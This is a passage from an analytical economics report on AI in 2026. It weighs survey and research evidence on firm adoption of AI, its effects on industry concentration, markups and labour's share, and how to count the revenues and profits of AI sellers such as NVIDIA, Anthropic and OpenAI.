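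A survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in the same months found a far higher rate, with about 70% of firms actively using AI (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). The rate for the United States alone was 78%, according to BABL AI's *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI*.

| Measure | Firms covered | Period | Share using AI |
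|---|---|---|---|
| At least one job advertisement mentions AI | US firms on Indeed | November 2025 | 6% |
| Used AI in a business function | US firms | November 2025 – January 2026 | 18% |
| Same, weighted by employment | US firms | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| Annual report scores 4 or 5 | S&P 500 | 2025 | 21% |
| Executive says the firm actively uses AI | US firms in the executive survey | November 2025 – January 2026 | 78% |

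The Census question covers only the previous two weeks, which probably explains some of the gap between 18% and 78%. The mix of firms also matters, because the Census figure includes huge numbers of very small businesses and counts each as much as a large one. A trend is meaningful only if all its figures come from the same survey and question.

### What executives say they have gained

Researchers can ask executives what AI has done for their firms, rather than compare firms with each other. This avoids the problem that firms using AI differ from others in many ways, but it relies on executives to judge how their firms would have done without AI.

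In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over 80% of firms reported that AI had no impact on either their employment or productivity over the previous three years. If that figure includes the 30% or so of firms that don't use AI, up to two in seven users may have seen an effect. The survey also found that firms using AI were typically younger and more productive than other firms, so simply comparing them with non-users would make AI look more profitable than it is. Over the following three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

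For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025. They reported results separately for small firms and for firms with at least 500 employees.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI spending expected in 2026 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median AI spending per employee expected in 2026 | $357 | $258 |
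| Effect of AI on output per worker in 2025 | +1.7% | +2.1% |
| Effect of AI on revenue in 2025 | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Expected effect on revenue in 2026 | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Expected effect on employment in 2026 | +0.1% | −0.7% |

Large firms reported about twice the revenue gain of small ones in 2025. Both groups expected the same gain for 2026, so these executives did not foresee AI shifting sales towards large firms. But they expected the effect on jobs to differ between the two groups. If large firms gain as much revenue as small ones while employing fewer people, their payroll will fall relative to sales unless pay rises to compensate.

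The amounts are rough because executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%" and the researchers used the middle of each band. An average of 1% could mean that a third of firms chose "1 to 5%" and the rest saw no change.

Executives also credited AI with much larger gains in output per worker than in revenue, although they reported almost no change in employment. If both answers were right, firms were either producing more than they sold or selling at lower prices. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably arises because extra output takes time to become revenue and because sales figures don't yet reflect better quality. The same gap would appear if executives were too optimistic about output per worker. Either way, revenue is the safer figure for judging whether AI users are gaining sales.

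The low cost of adopting AI may keep any advantage from lasting. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. A tool that a competitor can rent for a similar price per employee is unlikely to give a large firm the kind of lead that proprietary software did.

### The claim that 20% of companies capture 74% of AI's value

Consultancies publish more dramatic figures. PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* reports that 20% of companies capture 74% of "AI-driven returns". This does not necessarily mean that a fifth of firms collect three-quarters of the money AI generates.

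The figure comes from interviews with 1,217 senior executives, mainly at large listed companies in 25 sectors, according to the press release by PwC (2026). The executives reported their companies' revenue and efficiency gains from AI, and PwC combined the answers into a score relative to the median of each company's sector. It also asked about 60 management practices, such as staff training and the tracking of results, and combined those answers into an index of "AI fitness".

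The published scores measure gains in percentage points, not dollars. A company with $100 million in sales and a 20% gain earns $20 million from AI, while one with $100 billion in sales and a 5% gain earns $5 billion. The small company therefore accounts for 80% of the total when the percentages are added, but less than 0.5% when the dollars are.

Measuring from the median also creates a problem for the study's headline that the most AI-fit companies perform 7.2 times as well as the rest. The fifth of companies with the highest fitness scored 15.7, and the others averaged 2.2. But a score of zero means a company gained as much as the median company in its sector, and that gain could be large or nothing. The table shows what happens if the median company gained 5%.

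| | Published scores | With the median gain added |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI-fit fifth | 15.7 | 20.7 |
| Average of the other four-fifths | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Ratio | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Share of the total going to the most AI-fit fifth | 64% | 42% |

Both columns use the same answers and differ only in their starting point. The 74% is higher than the 64% in the table, presumably because it comes from ranking companies by their reported gains rather than their fitness. Ranking by gains always makes the top group look better. Some executives will also overestimate their gains from AI, which will tend to put their companies in the top fifth.

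The link between fitness and performance is also weaker than it looks, because the same executive answered both sets of questions. An executive who is enthusiastic about AI may rate both the company's training and its results highly, regardless of its actual accounts. PwC also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells advice on AI, and it designed a customer-service centre that the study presents as a success story.

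The study is reasonable evidence that executives at large companies report very uneven results from AI, which fits the finding that most firms see no effect. It can't show that AI users are taking a growing share of revenue, because that would require sales figures for at least two dates and data on the competitors that lost customers.

### OpenAI's gap between heavy and typical users

AI sellers can directly observe how much customers use their products. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares its typical business customers with "frontier firms", the 10% that use OpenAI's products most. It measures use in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. In June 2026, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

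These records show actual use, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or optimism. But OpenAI recalculates the top 10% every month, so the wider gap does not show that the same companies are pulling further ahead. A software company with one big coding project in June could be a frontier firm that month and a typical one in July. The records also leave out other sellers' products, so a company that moved its programmers to Anthropic's Claude would look as if it had cut back on AI.

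The growing gap also reflects a change in what customers use. By June, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business customers. An agent that rewrites a program can generate far more text than a person asking questions, even if the answers to those questions are worth more to the firm. An earlier OpenAI report counted messages per employee, and by that measure frontier firms were ahead by a factor of only two, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*.

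OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) calls output tokens a proxy for depth of use. Capelouto (2026) reports in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, accepts that heavy use does not necessarily mean high productivity.

A longer paper that OpenAI published at the same time did compare ChatGPT use with revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, reports, from a small table in that paper, that after adjustment for other differences, companies with higher revenue per employee did not use ChatGPT more intensively. The revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so they can't show whether using it raised sales. OpenAI employed three of the paper's five authors and paid the other two, both academics, as contractors.

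## How to tell whether AI use concentrates an industry

Firms that invest in AI can outgrow others without making their industry more concentrated. Suppose a leader with 40% of an industry's sales adopts AI and grows by 20%. Its share rises to 42% if its competitors grow by 10%, but falls to 38% if they grow by 30%, perhaps because they also use AI. Researchers therefore have to compare whole industries to find out whether AI concentrates sales.

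### Industries that hired AI staff between 2010 and 2018

Babina and colleagues made this comparison with the résumé measure they had used for single firms. They combined the listed firms in each of 275 US industries outside the technology sector, then compared the growth in each industry's share of AI workers with changes in its sales, employment and concentration. The table shows how much more each outcome typically rose in industries where the share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more. The adjusted figures account for the industry's sales, employment and average wage in 2010.

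| Outcome, 2010–2018 | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +17% | +17% |
| Employment | +20% | +20% |
| HHI | +180 points | +120 points |
| Largest firm's share of sales | +2.2 percentage points | +1.4 percentage points |

Because total sales rose, firms that invested in AI probably did not grow mainly by taking customers from listed competitors in the same industry. They could have taken customers from private firms or from other industries, which this comparison leaves out. Robots seem to have had a different effect, as Babina and colleagues cite research in which competitors lost more jobs than the firms that bought robots gained.

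The link with concentration is less certain. After adjustment, the links with both measures are significant only at the 10% level, and the measures cover concentration only among listed firms. Babina and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Economic Censuses of 2012 and 2017, which include private firms. Sales and employment again grew faster in industries that invested more in AI, though the difference was smaller than among listed firms. The link with the HHI was larger, and the four largest firms gained a significantly larger share of sales.

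The census result is the best evidence that concentration rose more in industries that used more AI, but the AI measure still covered only listed firms. If private companies did most of an industry's AI hiring, the industry would look as if it used little AI.

Neither test isolates the effect of AI. For single firms, the researchers had an instrument based on ties to universities, but they had none for industries. An industry that hired AI specialists in those years may also have been moving its business online, which could have favoured its largest firms even without AI.

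### The link after 2019

Firooz and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the résumé data with the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and extended it to 2025. Across the economy, that share rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to over 2.5% in 2025. They also took concentration and markups from listed firms' accounts. Their main results cover industries with at least five listed firms, of which there were 88 in the first period and 86 in the second. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

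| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 0.0807 (0.0170) | 0.0010 (0.0130) |
| HHI, in logarithms | 0.2617 (0.0420) | 0.0063 (0.0384) |
| Markup, in logarithms | 0.0518 (0.0273) | 0.0416 (0.0152) |

The first coefficient means that when one industry's share of AI job advertisements grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its largest firm's share of sales typically rose by 8.1 percentage points more. A firm with 30% of sales would have reached about 38%. For outcomes in logarithms, the coefficient is roughly a percentage change, so the HHI rose by about 30% more in the first period and 0.6% more in the second. The markup rose by 5% more in the first period and 4% more in the second.

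A standard error shows how precise an estimate is. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the largest firm's share, that gives a range of 4.7 to 11.5 percentage points in the first period and −2.5 to +2.7 points in the second. The two ranges do not overlap, so the change between the periods is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the second range doesn't show that AI had stopped concentrating industries, because it includes the 1.4 to 2.2 points that Babina and colleagues found for the earlier period. Their estimate and the 8.1-point estimate use different measures of AI, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that 8.1 points may be too high. If the true link in the first period was closer to two points, it may have changed much less than it appears to in the table.

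The markup result for 2010–2018 depends on which industries are included. When Firooz and colleagues added industries with fewer than five listed firms (for a total of 170 industries in the first period and 160 in the second), the markup coefficient for 2010–2018 fell from 0.0518 to −0.0021. The coefficient for 2019–2025 was 0.0349, still positive and significant. The link between AI use and concentration still changed between the two periods. Babina and colleagues had also found no change in markups at firms that invested in AI before 2019. The evidence that AI use and markups rise together therefore comes almost entirely from the later period.

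### Other explanations for the change

The sample is small, and its industries are not independent. A rise in interest rates, for example, affects all kinds of finance at once. Firooz and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the industries into 13 clusters, one for each broad sector. With so few clusters, standard errors calculated this way are often too small, so the ranges above may be too narrow.

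Another weakness is that concentration measured from company accounts tracks census concentration poorly. Requiring five listed firms in each industry doesn't fix this, because the data still omit private competitors and include foreign sales. The census test by Babina and colleagues supports the same conclusion for the first period, but Firooz and colleagues have no such support for the second.

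Job advertisements may also have become a worse measure of AI use. In 2012, a retailer that wanted to forecast demand with machine learning usually had to hire someone to build the system. In 2025 it could rent the software, and its job advertisements might never mention AI. If job advertisements become less accurate at showing which industries are adopting AI, the estimated link between AI use and concentration will shrink towards zero even if the true link is unchanged. The estimated link with markups did not shrink in the same way, which suggests that job advertisements still give some information about AI use.

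The later measure may also count jobs that have nothing to do with AI. Firooz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest keywords for generative AI, and the list includes "transformers" and "workflow automation". An engineering job working on a power company's electrical transformers could match the first keyword, and an office job that uses ordinary software could match the second.

The first period was also a long recovery from the financial crisis, while the second included the pandemic and high inflation. Large firms may have gained or lost market share in those years for other reasons that coincided with AI hiring. Firooz and colleagues describe their results as correlations and mark the August 2026 paper as an incomplete draft.

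Firooz and colleagues also calculated markups from the cost of goods sold, so replacing production workers with AI software can raise a firm's measured markup without raising its profit.

### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

To explain the change, Firooz and colleagues built a model in which firms differ in productivity and each decides whether to use AI. A firm without AI produces with ordinary labour alone. A firm with AI can replace some of that labour with a combination of AI and skilled workers, which lowers its cost per unit, but it must first pay a fixed cost to adopt the technology. It adopts if:

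profit with AI − fixed cost of adoption > profit without AI

More productive firms sell more, so they gain more from a lower cost per unit. They adopt AI first, and every firm above some level of productivity uses it. When AI gets cheaper, existing users buy more of it, cut their costs and gain market share, which raises concentration. But smaller firms also start to adopt it and win back some of those sales, which lowers concentration.

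In a hypothetical industry, one large firm has sales of 40 and ten small firms have sales of 6 each. The large firm adopts AI and grows by 25%. Later, five of the small firms adopt it and each grow by 50%.

| Stage | Large firm's sales | Small firms' sales | Large firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firm uses AI | 40 | 60 | 40% | 1,960 |
| Large firm adopts | 50 | 60 | 45% | 2,364 |
| Five small firms adopt | 50 | 75 | 40% | 1,974 |

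The large firm keeps all the sales it gained, but its share returns to 40% because the rest of the industry has grown. How far its share falls depends on how much the late adopters gain. If the five small firms grew by only 25%, as the large firm did, the large firm's share would fall to 42.6%, still above the original 40%.

Firooz and colleagues set the model's parameters to match US data on AI jobs, prices and adoption. They measured concentration by the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms. In the model, this share peaked when about 15% of firms used AI. It rose and then fell whether AI spread because it became cheaper or because the fixed cost of adopting it fell. About 18% of US firms already use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to lower concentration.

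Markups don't always follow concentration. Larger firms in the model charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. With the parameters Firooz and colleagues chose, a firm of roughly average size has a markup of 1.16, and one producing ten times as much has a markup of 1.32. When AI gets cheaper, the firms that use it keep part of the saving, so the average markup keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall. When the fixed cost of adoption falls instead, the average markup rises at first, then falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain sales.

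Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has spread mainly because it became cheaper, since AI use and markups rose together in their main sample in both periods. That inference is weaker for 2010–2018, because the larger sample shows no link between AI use and markups in those years.

### What the forecast of falling concentration assumes

The timing does not fit the model well. The link between AI use and concentration disappeared in data for 2019 to 2025, but the Census Bureau's old survey question put adoption at only about 6% of firms in autumn 2024 and 10% a year later. If concentration peaks when 15% of firms use AI, AI should have been raising concentration for nearly the whole period. Adoption among the firms in the test may have passed 15% sooner, because the old question was narrow and listed firms use AI more than others, but the model's threshold refers to all firms.

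The threshold is also imprecise. The model was calibrated to match an adoption rate of 18% but produces 15.2%, which is almost exactly where its concentration peaks. Calibrating it to a different survey would have changed the parameters and perhaps the peak. In the executive survey described in the last section, 78% of US firms used AI. The peak may also depend on how concentration is measured. When the fixed cost of adoption falls, the first new adopters belong to the largest tenth of firms and raise that group's share, while later ones come from outside the group and lower it. Firooz and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for the largest 1% of firms.

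Several assumptions make it easier for small firms to catch up:

- **AI producers can enter the market freely.** New producers keep arriving until profits only just cover the cost of entry. Their arrival makes AI cheaper for users, and with the chosen parameters, four times as many producers would halve the price. Each producer charges a markup of 50%, however large the market becomes.
- **Firms can buy and sell data.** Every firm sells the data its business generates in a competitive market, and AI producers buy them. A large firm therefore can't keep competitors from benefiting from its data by refusing to sell.
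- **Late adopters get the same technology.** They pay the same price for AI as earlier users, and experience gives the early users no extra advantage.
- **The number of firms that use or could use AI is fixed.** An early adopter can take sales from a competitor but can't drive it out of business.
- **No firm is enormous.** A firm at the 99th percentile of productivity is only about 26% more productive than the median firm, and each industry contains too many firms for any one of them to dominate.

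The first assumption is open to dispute. Korinek warns that large economies of scale and scope in foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, may make the market more concentrated. Firooz and colleagues justify free entry by pointing to a growing number of companies that make small, cheap language models. Even without new producers, better technology could make AI cheaper. But a few dominant producers might keep more of the savings, in which case fewer small firms would find AI worth adopting.

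The second assumption matters because data could give large firms a lasting lead. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the market for AI, Gans (2024) concludes that whether market power emerges and lasts depends heavily on whether firms can trade data. A hospital group that can't legally sell patient records, or a retailer that refuses to sell its customers' purchase histories, would not fit the model.

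Survey data do not yet show small firms catching up. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares adoption in four size groups. Under the old Census question, firms with at least 250 employees used AI most, and the three smaller groups had similar rates. Under the new question, the link between size and adoption is stronger. The answers to the two questions can't be compared over time, but large firms are ahead in both.

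### Whether data give large firms a lasting advantage

Babina and colleagues suggested that large firms gained more from AI because they had more data, but their industry results do not test this. In a version of Firooz and colleagues' model where a firm's own data improve its AI, concentration still rose and then fell as AI spread. A data advantage therefore does not necessarily keep concentration rising, but this result depends on the same assumptions about AI producers and late adopters.

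Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) argue in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* that AI's effect on market power depends on which part of the technology improves. In their model, raw data can overload and harm a firm that lacks the AI to process them. Cheaper computing therefore helps firms with a lot of raw data, while access to processed data helps firms with little computing capacity, because some of the processing is already done.

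They tested this with data from 2000 to 2023 and two events. The launch of Amazon Web Services in 2006 let firms rent computing capacity cheaply, and the introduction in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, made it easier to extract information from raw data such as text. According to a summary by Firooz and colleagues, cheaper cloud computing raised concentration by favouring large, data-rich firms, while transformers lowered concentration by helping smaller firms that used less AI.

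This could explain why the link between AI use and concentration disappeared after 2019, even if there is no adoption threshold. It would also mean that results from the 2010s are a poor guide to generative AI, because firms were using a different kind of AI then. But each event affected the whole economy at once, so the test has to separate its effects from those of everything else that happened around the same time, such as the financial crisis, which began soon after the first event. Few firms outside the technology sector used large language models before late 2022, so data ending in 2023 cover only the start of any effect from the second event.

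The cloud result also seems to conflict with Jin and McElheran's finding that rented computing was most valuable to young plants. Both findings can be true if young plants gained more from renting computers than from owning them, while data-rich firms gained more in total sales. Either way, cheap access to computing does not guarantee that small firms gain market share.

Firooz and colleagues report that Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, found a link between AI adoption and higher industry concentration in China. Like the US results for 2010–2018, this is an association across industries, but it makes it less likely that the early US pattern was limited to American listed companies.

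### AI that sets prices

AI can raise markups without changing anyone's market share if it helps firms learn what customers are willing to pay. Suppose a shop pays $5 for each item and has two customers, one willing to pay $10 and the other $8. If it has to charge both the same price, it makes the most profit, $6, by charging $8. If software can tell the customers apart, the shop can charge one $10 and the other $8, for a profit of $8. It still sells two items, but its average markup rises from 1.6 to 1.8 times cost. If every shop in the industry did the same, concentration would not change.

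At the ride-hailing company Uber, for example, staff at first raised prices by hand on busy nights to attract more drivers. Around 2012, the company began using algorithms to monitor rides and drivers and adjust prices automatically. It later added machine-learning models that predict demand.

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, identified other firms with such systems by looking for job advertisements that asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that required AI skills rose from 0.12% in 2010 to a peak of 1.61% in 2021. Larger firms, more productive firms and those that spent more on research were more likely to advertise these jobs.

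Adams and colleagues then compared listed firms from 2010 to 2023. When the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rose by one percentage point more, its sales typically grew by an extra 1.14% and its markup by an extra 0.26%. The table shows the results by number of employees in 2010, and stars mark estimates significant at the 1% level.

| Firms | Extra growth in sales | Extra growth in markup |
|---|---|---|
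| Smallest third | 0.40% | −0.15% |
| Middle third | 1.75%* | 1.19%* |
| Largest third | 3.18%* | −0.20% |

The largest firms gained the most in sales but did not gain in markups, while medium-sized firms gained in both. This contradicts the summary in the San Francisco Fed paper, also co-written by Zheng Liu, that AI pricing was associated with higher markups "especially for large firms". The sales results fit the claim that AI helps large firms grow, but the markup results do not support the claim that it lets the largest firms earn more on each sale.

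These estimates have some of the same weaknesses as the industry results. Job advertisements miss firms that rent pricing software, and small firms are more likely to rent it. Markups are again based on sales divided by the cost of goods sold. The sample of about 4,000 observations also counts most firms four times, once for each quarter. If the quarters add little new information, the true standard errors could be up to twice as large. The average markup result would then no longer be significant, but the result for medium-sized firms still would be.

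*Data and Markups* presents a model in which better information can raise or lower markups. Firms with better forecasts face less risk, which lowers the markup they need, but they also invest more, which raises markups. They also shift production towards their most profitable goods, so an industry's average markup can rise even if the markup on every product stays the same.

### AI use and labour's share

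None of the US industry comparisons above tested whether labour's share fell more where firms used more AI, but the results for sales and employment give some indirect evidence. In the industries that Babina and colleagues studied, employment grew slightly more than sales between 2010 and 2018. If pay per worker stayed the same, payroll would have risen slightly as a percentage of sales. The difference is within the estimates' margins of error, but it gives no sign that AI lowered labour's share in those years.

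A Census Bureau survey provides similar evidence. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used it to study firms' adoption of AI, robots and other automation technologies. According to Babina and colleagues, the paper found higher output per worker at firms that used robots or specialised software, but no such link for AI. Without higher output per worker, a firm's labour share falls only if it pays its workers less.

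AI pricing may be different, since firms that adopted it increased sales slightly more than employment. The estimates by Adams and colleagues imply that if AI's share of pricing jobs rose by ten percentage points and pay per worker did not change, payroll would fall from 20% of sales to about 19.5%. This difference is also within the margins of error.

The link between AI use and markups after 2019 suggests how labour's share could fall even if concentration does not rise. At a firm with a labour share of 60%, a 4% higher markup would lower that share to about 57.7% if labour's weight in production stayed the same. But if the markup rose only because the firm replaced production workers with salaried software staff, whose pay counts as overhead, the labour share might not fall at all, because the new staff's pay is still labour income.

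## How to count what the sellers of AI earn

AI sellers' share of revenue is hard to measure because many sellers are each other's customers. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an application that drafts contracts. The application company pays $60 to a model developer, which pays $50 to a cloud provider for computing capacity. The cloud provider pays $40 to a chip maker, which, for simplicity, buys nothing.

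| Seller | Revenue | Paid to the next seller | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Model developer | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Cloud provider | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Chip maker | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 100 |

The four companies report $250 of revenue, but the law firm paid only $100. If the cloud provider bought the chip maker, total revenue would fall to $210, although the law firm would still pay $100 and the sellers would still have $100 of value added to divide.

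Adding up companies' revenue counts some sales more than once in other industries too, so doing it for AI sellers doesn't necessarily exaggerate their share of all corporate revenue. But that share will rise if AI companies buy more from each other, even if users spend no more on AI.

### What chip makers, cloud providers and developers report

Unlike in the example, much of the money in 2026 comes from sources other than users. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October. The model developers Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $27 billion between July and September, a quarter as much. Many of the chips serve other companies, and buyers expect to use them for years. Even so, chip sales on this scale depend on cloud providers' other profits, borrowing and investors, as well as what users pay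 for AI today.

The table shows each company's latest quarter, in billions of dollars.

| | NVIDIA | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 20% | 47% | almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 2 times | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Operating profit, after pay in shares | +77.5 | −0.6 | −13.5 |

NVIDIA kept 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, up from 63 cents a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%.

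Anthropic's results come from the documents for its stock-market listing, which it filed in October 2026 and updated on 2 November to add the third quarter. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and two Fortune articles by Beatrice Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

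| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating profit | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $2 billion of such donations and $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

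Headlines reported a much larger loss, Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Nolan reports that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and when the notes became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss for the same six months, $0.7 billion, is a far better guide to what it earns from selling AI.

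OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports about documents for investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion.

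Cloud providers are the hardest sellers to assess because the cloud results that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet report also include ordinary storage and databases. Meta uses most of its AI chips in its own services, so it is mainly an AI user. These companies' spending is easier to see in their suppliers' accounts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of NVIDIA's filing, reports $60.1 billion in quarterly sales to "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres. At that rate, these customers spend about $240 billion a year on NVIDIA's products alone.

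Anthropic's accounts show how much a developer pays cloud providers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing capacity in the second quarter, or 48% of its revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, it had earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

### Why OpenAI's revenue could be $50 billion or $70 billion

In autumn 2026, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue for September at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) then put it at $50 billion. Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI counts sales through partners.

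Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just $80 of revenue. If its other costs are $70, its profit is $10 either way, but its margin is 10% by the first method and 12.5% by the second. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while Dina reports that OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

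The choice of method affects comparisons because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But Anthropic probably earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter by either method. If OpenAI's $10 billion rose in the same proportion as the annualised figure, which went from $50 billion to $70 billion, it would be $14 billion. That is still below Anthropic's $17 billion. Under the narrower method, Anthropic's revenue would fall to $10 billion only if the cloud companies kept more than four-fifths of what customers pay through them.

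Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. If OpenAI did so, its $50 billion figure means it earned about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion a month in July and August. Multiplying the whole quarter's revenue by four gives only $40 billion. Neither figure is a year of actual sales, and comparing one company's annualised revenue with another's revenue over the past twelve months favours the first company if both are growing.

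### The sellers' share of revenue and profits

Frost and colleagues' figure of 11% for the largest AI companies includes their other products as well as AI. It could also rise now just because Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic was already selling AI as a private company, but a measure of listed companies can now include its revenue of about $68 billion a year.

NVIDIA is a better test case because data centres provide 93% of its revenue. The table multiplies its quarterly results by four and compares them with fixed totals for US corporate sales and profits. The sales total, $50 trillion, is a round number chosen for illustration. The profit total, $4.3 trillion, is O'Trakoun's 13.9% applied to gross domestic income of roughly $31 trillion.

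| NVIDIA, at an annual rate | August–October 2025 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $228bn | $463bn |
| Share of US corporate sales | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Operating profit | $144bn | $310bn |
| Share of US corporate profits | 3.3% | 7.2% |

These shares are approximate, partly because NVIDIA's figures are worldwide and its operating profit follows different rules from official profit statistics. Their change over the year is more reliable. If total sales and profits had both grown by 6%, the 2026 shares would be 0.9% and 6.8%, still about twice those of 2025. NVIDIA therefore fits the concentration claim, because it sells more relative to the rest of the economy, and the profit claim, because it earns more on each sale.

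Profits, unlike revenues, can be added along the supply chain because each seller has already deducted what it paid the others. Adding the operating losses of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI to NVIDIA's profit reduces the 2026 profit share from 7.2% to 5.9%.

NVIDIA's growth also shows roughly how much one seller could affect labour's share. Its quarterly gross profit of $86.6 billion is a rough measure of its value added, since it buys its chips from outside manufacturers. Operating expenses, which include most of its staff's pay, were $9.2 billion, so labour's share of that value added was probably no more than about 11%. At an annual rate, gross profit rose by $179 billion in a year and operating expenses by $14 billion. Adding those amounts to a US business sector with about $23.6 trillion of output and a labour share of 53% would lower the share by about a third of a percentage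 point. That is a large effect for one company, but it is probably an upper estimate because it treats all of NVIDIA's worldwide gross profit as US output and assumes that no other firm's income changed.

Stock-market value can't stand in for any of these shares. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). It closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That drop reduced the company's value by about $260 billion, almost eight times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*) while losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales.

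### How chip costs enter the accounts

The law-firm example treats the chips as if the cloud provider used them up within a year. In real accounts, the yearly depreciation charge depends on how long the provider expects the chips to last.

Suppose a cloud provider buys $60 million of chips. Customers pay $30 million a year to use them, and electricity and other running costs are $8 million a year.

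| | Expected life of six years | Expected life of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | 30 | 30 |
| Running costs | 8 | 8 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Profit per year | 12 | 2 |

If newer chips make these worthless after three years, the provider has earned $6 million in total. With the six-year estimate, it reports $36 million of profit over those three years and then has to write off the remaining $30 million of their cost, so its early profits look too high.

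Even a correct estimate can make the chain look very profitable during a building boom. A chip maker with a 75% margin records a $45 million profit when it sells the chips. The cloud provider spreads the cost of the chips over six years and records another $12 million in the first year. Together they report a $57 million profit, although users have paid only $30 million. If the cloud provider then stops buying chips, the chip maker doesn't earn another $45 million. Adding the sellers' profits together doesn't double-count revenue, but in a boom the total includes income that depends on users paying in later years.

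Chip purchases are large enough for the estimated life to matter. NVIDIA's data-centre sales run at about $430 billion a year. If buyers spread the cost of a year's purchases over five years, they deduct $86 billion a year. If they spread it over three, they deduct $143 billion, which would lower their combined yearly profit by another $57 billion. NVIDIA began shipping its new Vera Rubin systems in 2026. New generations of chips can reduce what customers will pay to rent older ones, even though the older ones still work.

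Free cash flow, which is cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, is a useful check because it counts equipment when the company pays for it. In the example, the cloud provider's first-year free cash flow is −$38 million even though it reports a profit. For Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, a widening gap between profit and free cash flow would show that spending on new equipment was much higher than depreciation.

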